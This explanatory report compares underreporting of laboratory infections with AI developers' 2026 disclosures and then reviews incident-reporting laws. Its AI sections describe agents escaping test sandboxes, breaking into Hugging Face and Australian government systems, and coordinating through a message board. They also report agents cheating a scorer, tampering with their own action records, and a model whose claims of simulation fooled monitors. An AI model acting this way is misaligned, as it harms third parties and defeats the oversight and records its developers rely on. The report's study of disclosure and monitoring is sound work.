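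In the worldwide review, a single *Salmonella* outbreak equaled about a third of the total, so one outbreak more or less would change the apparent trend. The review found 51 pathogens, and Garbuglia and colleagues report that procedural errors explained 69.3% of the events. That percentage describes the accidents that people investigated and published. People are less likely to write a paper on what went wrong when an infection has no known cause.

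An older comparison measures more directly what journals leave out. The American microbiologist Robert Pike compiled 3,921 cases of laboratory infection from 1935 to 1974, and only 2,465 of them had been published. The Asia-Pacific review gives the published share as 64%, but its numbers work out to 63%.

The true share of infections that went unpublished was probably larger, because Pike's figures omit infections that nobody mentioned to him. His cases also came mostly from research and animal laboratories. Hospital laboratories may have published a smaller proportion, because their staff handle unknown infections every day and have less reason to write papers. His figures are also more than fifty years old.

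The Asia-Pacific review found just 27 published reports from 1982 to 2016, for a region with almost 60% of the world's people. High-income countries and territories supplied 21 of them. Australia had seven, while China and India had two each. This pattern probably reflects where people report infections more than where infections happen, since it is hard to believe that Australian laboratories infected their staff more often than Chinese and Indian laboratories combined. The number of laboratories may explain part of the difference, and the search covered only papers in English.

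In *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, David Manheim and Gregory Lewis tried to get around the limits of journals by adding newspapers, books, government documents and the results of records requests. They counted 71 events. Their catalogue differs from the other counts in that it includes only pathogens that could serve as weapons or need similar safeguards, and it counts deliberate attacks and weapons tests as well as accidents. It also leaves out unconfirmed exposures.

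Manheim and Lewis did not search systematically, so another team using the same approach might find a different set of events. Their table also contains errors, such as classing smallpox as a bacterium and placing Singapore in the United States. They describe their total of 71 as "at best a generously underestimated lower bound" for the United States, and think it may miss even more elsewhere. The catalogue is useful as proof that certain events happened, but dividing 71 by the number of years would not give an accident rate.

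### Events that never reach the regulator

Manheim and Lewis note that laboratories properly report many events that never become public, so the authorities may know about an accident even if nothing was published. The question for regulators is how many accidents are neither made public nor reported to them.

The US select agent programme has the longest run of figures. *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States* (Henkel, Miller and Weyant, 2012) counted 727 reports to CDC from 2004 to 2010. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) says that 639 of these concerned releases, and that 11 releases led to a laboratory-acquired infection. *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (CIDRAP News, 2013) lists six infections with *Brucella*, four with the bacterium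 that causes tularaemia and one with a soil fungus. None of those infected died or infected anyone else.

Henkel and colleagues worked at CDC, the agency that received the reports, and could count only what laboratories had sent in. There is independent evidence that some sent nothing. Manheim and Lewis compared the official reports with records that the Sunshine Project had obtained for 2003 to 2006, and found that the reports lacked many of the events in those records, as well as several accidents that had already become public in other ways. Some of the missing events may not have met the legal definition of a release, so the comparison can't establish what percentage of releases went unreported, but it shows that the 639 reports are incomplete.

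From 2013 to 2015, 201 of the 275 registered institutions reported no theft, loss or release. CDC worried that institutions that went years without reporting any might be hiding events or failing to notice them, and asked the inspector general to investigate.

The HHS inspector general's office surveyed 21 institutions. Fourteen had reported at least one event since registering. The other seven never had, and said that nothing reportable had happened. The office found no evidence to the contrary. These seven were also smaller, averaging three laboratories each compared with nine among the others, which could explain why they had no events to report.

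This is weak reassurance, because the office chose the 21 institutions itself rather than at random and did not check their answers. It relied on CDC's inspections, which had not cited any of the seven for failing to report. But CDC's inspectors had also missed the infection at Texas A&M. Inspectors can check an accident log, but they may miss an accident that nobody recorded.

Ten of the 21 institutions named an obstacle to reporting, and eight of those mentioned fear of the consequences, mainly punishment or a damaged reputation. Some also disliked the form because it puts a scientist's accidental splash in the same category as a theft, which to many institutions suggested a crime. Joseph Kanabrocki, a biosafety official at the University of Chicago, similarly told CIDRAP News he thought that treating exposures as ordinary occupational accidents would encourage people to report them.

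### Exposures that nobody notices

Even an honest laboratory will miss some exposures. Canada's figures show this best because its law covers many laboratories and requires them to report exposures even when nobody became ill. From 2016 to 2021, laboratories there reported 322 exposure incidents involving 668 people. Nine of those people developed confirmed infections, and none of the nine infected anyone else.

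El Jaouhari and colleagues found that staff had recognised four of the nine exposures when they happened. In the other five, the worker fell ill first, and investigators counted back through the incubation period to look for a cause. In two of those cases, they never found one.

These five infections imply a larger number of unnoticed exposures that did no harm. If staff recognised the remaining 313 incidents at the time, then 317 recognised incidents produced four infections, or about one in 80. At the same rate, five infections would require about 400 unrecognised incidents, which is more than the total number of incidents that laboratories reported.

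The calculation is very rough, because one infection more or less would change it considerably. Workers who know they were exposed can get preventive treatment, so an unrecognised exposure is probably more likely to cause illness. The real number of hidden incidents may therefore be well below 400, but it is unlikely to be close to five.

The American figures suggest the same thing. One of CDC's annual reports to Congress lists 46 reports of possible releases. Officials confirmed five, all of which they had learned of because laboratory workers fell ill, seven in total. Experiments with fluorescent tracers also suggest that small accidents happen easily. Garbuglia and colleagues cite error rates of one to 26 per 1,000 pipetting steps, depending partly on the worker's experience. Most such errors would infect nobody, and hardly any would lead to a report.

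A pathogen could escape and start an outbreak without anyone tracing it to the laboratory, according to a simulation by Merler and colleagues. They modelled a new influenza strain carried out of a Dutch laboratory by one infected worker, and assumed that health authorities would be watching laboratory staff and their families closely. When the authorities had a 60% chance of identifying each infected close contact, up to 5% of the simulated escapes went undetected. With a 40% chance, up to 15% did. In these cases the virus spread unnoticed beyond colleagues and relatives to people with no link to the laboratory.

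The percentages follow from assumed detection rates, so they do not estimate how many escapes the world has missed. They also depend on the disease. Merler and colleagues note that up to half of influenza infections may come from people without symptoms, whereas such transmission is negligible for SARS, so a SARS escape is easier to detect. Even so, the Beijing SARS outbreak took about four weeks to recognise, which suggests that the simulation is optimistic in assuming watchful authorities.

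### Does a rise in reports mean more accidents?

Laboratories sent CDC 16 reports of thefts, losses and releases in 2004 and 269 in 2010, an almost 17-fold increase. CDC officials attributed the increase to training and outreach, including guidance that came out in early 2008, rather than to more accidents. Other universities had presumably also seen from the Texas A&M scandal, which broke in 2007, what could happen if they didn't report incidents.

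Much of the growth came from laboratories that were not registered to keep select agents but had encountered one by chance, usually while testing a patient's sample. By 2009 they were sending slightly more reports than registered laboratories. Kanabrocki was surprised that there were so many. These laboratories had been receiving infected samples all along, so it is likely that many of them had not known they had to report.

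Canada had a smaller jump, which coincided with a new form.

| Year | Active licences | Exposure incidents | Incidents per 100 licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 835 | 43 | 5.15 |
| 2017 | 905 | 42 | 4.64 |
| 2018 | 985 | 93 | 9.44 |
| 2019 | 996 | 61 | 6.12 |
| 2020 | 999 | 39 | 3.90 |
| 2021 | 1,027 | 44 | 4.28 |
| 2022 | 1,048 | 39 | 3.72 |

In March 2018 the Public Health Agency of Canada added questions to its reporting form that gave specific examples of human factors, such as a manager who allows too little time to do a job safely. Laboratories named human factors as a cause 13 times in 2017 and 53 times in 2018. Balbontin and colleagues think the examples helped people recognise their own part in an accident. The new form probably explains much of the change in the incidents' apparent causes, though it may not explain why the number of incidents doubled.

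Reports have since risen again. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) lists 63 confirmed exposure incidents in 2023, over 50% more than in 2022. In the United States, laboratories reported 158 releases of select agents in 2020, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2021), and 273 in 2024. None of the 2024 releases made anyone ill. More reports with no illnesses would be a good sign if laboratories had begun to report trivial exposures they used to ignore, but the totals alone are not enough to confirm this.

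A fall in reports can be just as misleading. On 16 January 2025 the US government removed three species of *Brucella* from the select agent list, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. *Brucella* had caused six of the 11 infections reported from 2004 to 2010, so future totals may drop even if no laboratory becomes safer. Under these rules, Texas A&M would no longer have to report the *Brucella* infection it concealed in 2006.

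#### The missing denominator

Comparing the safety records of two laboratories or two countries requires knowing how many hours of dangerous work each does, but almost nobody publishes that figure. Ten exposures in a million hours, for example, is a better record than two in a thousand hours.

Canada divides the number of incidents by the number of licences, which is better than using no denominator, but one licence may cover a large institute and another a single room. The number of licences also stays the same when work stops. In 2020 Canada had three more licences than in 2019 but 36% fewer exposure incidents. The pandemic had closed or disrupted many laboratories, so people may have had fewer accidents only because they spent less time working in them.

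The American figures have a different problem. Dividing the 273 releases by the 8,902 people who had approval to handle select agents in 2024 would not give a valid rate per worker, because unregistered laboratories report releases too, and their staff are not among the 8,902. Those laboratories sent 89 of the 158 release reports in 2020.

CDC officials calculated an infection rate for registered laboratories from the 11 infections over seven years and about 10,000 approved workers. The rate was 1.6 per 10,000 workers a year, compared with 15.9 to 22.3 occupational illnesses per 10,000 in other research and development facilities. The comparison makes the laboratories look safer than it should, because their rate counts only diagnosed and reported infections with select agents, while the other counts work-related illness of every kind.

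Even the number of laboratories outside the select agent programme is uncertain. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reported in 2009 that no federal agency was responsible for tracking all high-containment laboratories. Merler and colleagues cite a figure of 1,362 level 3 laboratories in the United States in 2008.

The US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick has published one of the more useful denominators for incident rates, the number of times people entered its laboratories. In 2010, people entered the level 3 laboratories 40,631 times and had 34 safety incidents, a rate of 0.084%. The rate in the level 4 laboratories was 0.054%. A year later, the level 4 rate was almost five times as high, at 0.261%, after the institute started recording pinholes and small tears in the outer layer of gloves to find out which brands performed badly.

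## What have AI developers disclosed about their own incidents?

AI developers found more incidents once they started looking, as the army institute at Fort Detrick had. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, admitted that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, then searched its test logs and found three more break-ins. A wider search at OpenAI uncovered intrusions into Australian government websites. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

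The incidents involved AI agents, models that use software tools to work through a task with little human help. The developers were training or testing them without the full safeguards of their public products, and nobody had told the agents to attack a real organisation.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems after getting out of a test environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off from the internet. The agents obtained some of Hugging Face's credentials and downloaded four private collections of code.

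Hugging Face detected the attack itself and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. The company had worked out that an AI agent was responsible but did not know which model the agent ran on. It had informed law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

OpenAI did not at first know that it was involved either. According to its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network. The next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. The investigators contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and the two companies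 realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

Counting from 11 July, the discovery delay was nine days. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected its models to the incident and told the public a day later. Tom's Hardware, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, ran the headline *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. The headline is roughly accurate but could give the impression that OpenAI withheld the news. For almost all of that time, OpenAI had not made the connection.

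The delay could easily have been longer. The agents' attack on OpenAI's own network triggered the alert on 19 July, not their attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network, the company might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, which had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

#### What did OpenAI know before the attack?

OpenAI had several warnings before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared server, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to a test of hacking skills, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

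On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI shut the server down, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the following day.

On 6 July OpenAI had also reported one of the weaknesses to the company that makes the server software. OpenAI dealt promptly with the software flaw, but not with the behaviour of the agents that had exploited it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the leaders handling the July outage had not understood the significance of the agents' messages, although another team had seen some of them in May. OpenAI also conceded in the technical report that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

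Most of these warnings were near misses, because the agents damaged only OpenAI's own systems. But on 26 May, agents found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack. It described the episode three months later, in the August report.

#### How did OpenAI's account change?

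OpenAI (2026) made the first announcement, under a headline about the two companies partnering "to address security incident during model evaluation". The announcement named one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, and said a more capable unreleased model had also taken part. It did not give the date of the attack or when OpenAI discovered it, and it did not mention the earlier warnings. OpenAI called its findings preliminary and promised more.

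OpenAI disclosed more on 28 July. It said that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts in other tests. It added that the unreleased model was an internal prototype it had never planned to release. At about the same time, Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem, to which OpenAI had contributed. Fortune (2026) compared the post-mortem with OpenAI's update, which consisted of seven bullet points.

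On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI staff described the agents' message board. OpenAI's full technical report followed on 26 August, together with a 91-page study by METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study AI risks. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises both.

The outside study changed the explanation for the attack. OpenAI had written in July that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make the automatic scorer accept answers they had reached by cheating.

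METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that used the message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Some also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. This matters for disclosure because those records are the main evidence available to a developer and any outside reviewer.

#### What is still missing?

Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's report omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents and contains no code, whereas Hugging Face's post-mortem includes code and evidence from its systems. She also noted that OpenAI's report leaves out the agents' messages that the company had shown at Black Hat. That criticism is only partly fair, because the summary OpenAI published the same day quotes several messages.

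A larger gap concerns what OpenAI's staff did. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their study could not assess why staff let the test continue on 27 June, or why one team's observations in May did not reach the people who needed to know. The security firm CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's key findings, but it was working for the company's lawyers. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it had handled the earlier signals.

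Some security researchers also doubted that the incident revealed as much about the models as OpenAI suggested. OpenAI had described the test environment as "highly isolated". Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted by Tom's Hardware, argued that any model able to do these things had not been fully contained, and called the incident a failure of control. The August report partly supports both interpretations. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, but OpenAI had also restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server.

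### Anthropic's three incidents, and then a fourth

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on Thursday 23 July and eventually covered 141,006 test runs. On the first day staff saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By Friday they had identified three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The tests had an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built them, knew about.

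Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In the most serious case, Claude extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The package registry's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour, but the removal did not alert Anthropic.

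The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so its discovery delay was between 12 and 16 weeks. The notification delay was then three days, including a weekend, and the public heard three days later. Anthropic published before it had reached the third organisation. This was defensible because Anthropic did not name any of the victims, though the third may have learned about the incidents from the news.

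#### How did Anthropic's explanation change?

Anthropic said publicly in July that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was mostly to blame, rather than the models' own tendencies. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and Anthropic thought that Claude therefore mistook the real systems for part of a simulation.

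Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, already gave more weight to the models' behaviour. In its full assessment, published on 9 September, Anthropic went further and withdrew part of the July explanation. Its researchers now thought that the models had leaned towards believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still carried out attacks, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

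Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written in its reasoning. In July, Anthropic had also cited grounds for "cautious optimism" because one model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. But when researchers reran the model from different points in the incident, it continued attacking most of the time.

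The September assessment also reported that records were deleted in the most serious case, damage that the July account had not mentioned. Anthropic did not say whether it learned of the deletion only after the July account.

#### The incident that the first search missed

The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent to find relevant transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a run. The search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while preparing material for METR, and Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September.

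The discovery delay was therefore between six and eight months. Anthropic has not said when in August it found the incident or when it told the victims, but by 9 September it had notified everyone affected. Its 31 August update discussed only its three earlier incidents and a separate British one.

Anthropic partly blames both the missed incident and the faulty explanation on its wish to disclose quickly. Singapore's health ministry took a similar risk of error in 2003, when it announced a SARS case before doctors had settled the details. The victims in Anthropic's first three incidents learned of them six weeks before the company finished its assessment. Early notice was probably more useful than a correct account of what Claude believed to a victim whose stolen credentials might still work.

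Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. These terms are broader than OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face study, at least in the dates they cover. Anthropic also promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

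### OpenAI and Services Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. When it could not get the data it was looking for from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, which is run by a different agency, Services Australia. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or personal information.

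Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released on 23 November after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. The times below are Australian, which is why some American accounts date the intrusion to 18 June.

| Stage | From | To | Length | Who caused the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
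| Discovery | Intrusion, 19 June | OpenAI documents it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI |
| Notification | OpenAI documents it, by 12 August | Email to Services Australia, 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Reading the email | 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 35½ hours | Both |
| Informing the Prime Minister's office | Email read, 11 September | 19 September | 8 days | Government |
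| Telling the public | Prime Minister's office hears, 19 September | Announcement, 23 September | 4 days | Government |

The public learned of the intrusion 96 days after it happened. OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 days of the delay, and the government was mostly responsible for the remaining 13.

#### Why did OpenAI take so long?

OpenAI found the intrusion by going back over billions of old test and training runs, a search that it began after the Hugging Face attack. If it had been monitoring its agents properly in June, it might have noticed within hours. But it had no particular reason to search until 20 July, and after that it needed at most 23 days to find the intrusion. (정 (2026), in *AI가 접근제한 우회해 호주 정부 비공개 자료 열람⋯책임은 누구에게*, dates the discovery to 11 August. The time difference probably explains the one-day gap.)

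The next 29 days are much harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Yet it had told Hugging Face in less than a day, while its understanding of that attack was still preliminary. Hugging Face was already investigating and had gone public, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion, and Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

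OpenAI had opportunities to mention the Medicare intrusion sooner. Its security team had documented the intrusion two weeks before the company published its long report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. In early September, Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles later said that Altman had not mentioned the intrusion, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). It is unclear whether Altman knew about it at the time.

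OpenAI eventually sent a five-paragraph email to an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had read internal files, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but it presented the matter as a "security vulnerability". An employee reading the inbox could easily have mistaken the email for another tip about a software flaw, when OpenAI was reporting its own intrusion into a government system.

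#### Why did the government take another 13 days?

Services Australia checked the inbox only once a day, so nobody read the email until the afternoon of Friday 11 September. Staff began checking the claim on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday 15 September. The agency alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity authority, the same day.

The warning then moved slowly through the rest of the government. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny, although the email had offered a briefing 12 days earlier.

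Some delay before a public announcement was reasonable, because publicising a weakness before staff have fixed it can help other attackers, and the agency was still investigating and strengthening its systems in the week after it read the email. That doesn't explain why the agency took so long to ask OpenAI what had happened. The released messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

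Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public on Wednesday 23 September, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). He was attending the United Nations, where he also described the intrusion in a speech. He told Altman that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

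#### What did OpenAI promise, and did it change?

OpenAI apologised five days later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, it accepted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. It had intended to give the agencies a detailed account at the end of its investigation, but acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026), OpenAI named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk.

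Kwon made the most specific promise about disclosure at the parliamentary hearing on 6 October, saying that OpenAI would tell those affected even when it had only partial information, and would use "all the right channels" to inform several parts of a government. Australia was considering a law requiring such reports, which the company said it would welcome.

On 29 September, the day after the date on its apology, OpenAI discovered that its agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website in June and obtained non-public historical data on bushfires. It informed the state government and the Australian Signals Directorate after a 48-hour review, and the incident became public on 2 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) gives these dates, again relaying the Guardian. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*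 (2026) confirms the 2 October date.

The notification delay had fallen from at least 29 days to about two. That was a real improvement, but OpenAI was under unusual pressure that week, with a parliamentary hearing a few days away. The discovery delay was still between three and four months. The number of affected Australian sites also remained slightly uncertain. Bot Mutiny called the New South Wales site the sixth, while Information Age reported "at least five" a few days later.

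In its August report, OpenAI had already said it planned to define which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate and to settle who can halt a test or coordinate messages to affected parties. It promised such messages only "where appropriate", so the reasoning that delayed the email to Services Australia could still apply.

OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, using around 7,000 specialised processors and its own models to review about 50 petabytes of data. On 6 October, Kwon told the inquiry that the company had found no Australian incidents beyond those already public, but the review was continuing.

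### Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute

Other developers have made similar admissions. In August 2026, CNN reported that Meta had confirmed an intrusion (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's models had entered three companies' systems during tests (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

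On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Unlike the tests in Anthropic's four incidents, this one was meant to give the model internet access.

The institute's case is the only one here in which a state body ran the test and disclosed the incident. Anthropic built the model but did not run the test, so this was not strictly a developer incident. The institute had no product to protect, but it exists to test AI safely and so had a reputation to lose. Anthropic said at the end of August that it was also analysing the incident, and on 9 September it was still planning a detailed assessment of the transcripts.

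### Who noticed the incidents?

| Incident | Discovery delay | Notification delay | Publication delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 1 day |
| Anthropic: first three | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days, with one victim not reached by 30 July | 3 days |
| Anthropic: fourth | 6 to 8 months | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI: Services Australia | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 13 days |
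| OpenAI: New South Wales | 3 to 4 months | About 2 days | About 1 day |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have noticed an intrusion before a developer reported it. It runs a technology platform and had automated attack detection. Its case also had the shortest discovery delay, partly because of OpenAI's own alert. Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July all learned from the developer involved.

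The Hugging Face attack also led to most of the other discoveries. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's admission, and OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion when the attack prompted it to review its older records. Without the attack, Anthropic might still not have found the January and April incidents in its logs. A developer that has not searched its records can truthfully say it knows of no incidents.

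Anthropic's first search did not find everything. Its second covered about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as the first, and an initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The second search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity, which is good evidence that Anthropic has not overlooked another serious case in those records.

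But the reviewer was itself an AI model, and new monitors of a related kind had missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic tested them. These monitors read a model's reasoning to detect dangerous behaviour. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true and concluded that nobody was being harmed.

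## What must AI developers report by law?

It is unclear whether any law required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models), but only California's was in force at the time. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act already required developers to report serious incidents. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could not enforce that duty until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack.

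### Triggers, deadlines and penalties

| Rules | What developers must report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
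| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | As under the Act | None of its own |

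California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of these developers must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined. The maximum fine is less than what OpenAI says it spends in two days searching its old records for incidents.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the deadline can also start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging the investigation. In all three states, a developer that discovers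 an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Illinois's governor signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, five days before the Hugging Face attack began. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits. The yearly audits begin in 2028 and cover the developer's published safety framework. The auditors don't have to check whether the developer reported every incident. But the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so the auditors should at least learn whether anyone at the developer is looking for such incidents.

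A state report can be very brief. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting forms also include a question about whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests and will instead publish yearly summaries without names, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

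The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks for much more. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The deadline is probably longer for a death than for a cybersecurity breach because a model's part in a death is harder to establish. Each period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

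The first report must identify the victims, the model and the chain of events, as far as the company knows them. Updates follow at least every four weeks until the company has dealt with the incident. A final report, including an analysis of the causes, is due within 60 days after that.

OpenAI and Google agreed to the code, but Meta refused, citing "legal uncertainties", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The Act still applies to Meta, whose model also broke into another company's systems during a test. Because Meta has not promised to meet the five-day deadline, it only has to meet the Act's vaguer standard of "without undue delay".

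### Was the Hugging Face attack a critical safety incident?

Within days of OpenAI's admission, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena examined whether the state laws required the company to report the attack. They conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. The three states define a critical safety incident using the same four categories.

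| Category | Does the Hugging Face attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No. Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No. The damage was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | No. OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
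| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |

(A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds.)

The incident falls outside the second category only because it did too little damage. The laws list three kinds of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk, and the agents' conduct resembled two of them: carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control. If they had done the same to a hospital network and more than 50 patients had died, OpenAI would clearly have had to report it, though the authorities would almost certainly have known by then that something had gone wrong.

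The fourth category is the only one that doesn't require harm, but it has several conditions, and an incident must meet all of them.

Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, because they got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents may instead simply have used every available means to complete the task. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The later study by METR and Redwood Research found that some agents had tried to tamper with the records of their actions, which makes deception more likely.

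The attack also happened during a test, but Arnold and Llerena think this arguably does not rule it out, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills in a sealed environment. There is no sign that OpenAI meant to find out whether models would deceive it or attack a real company. OpenAI could answer that any test of hacking encourages a model to defeat security controls.

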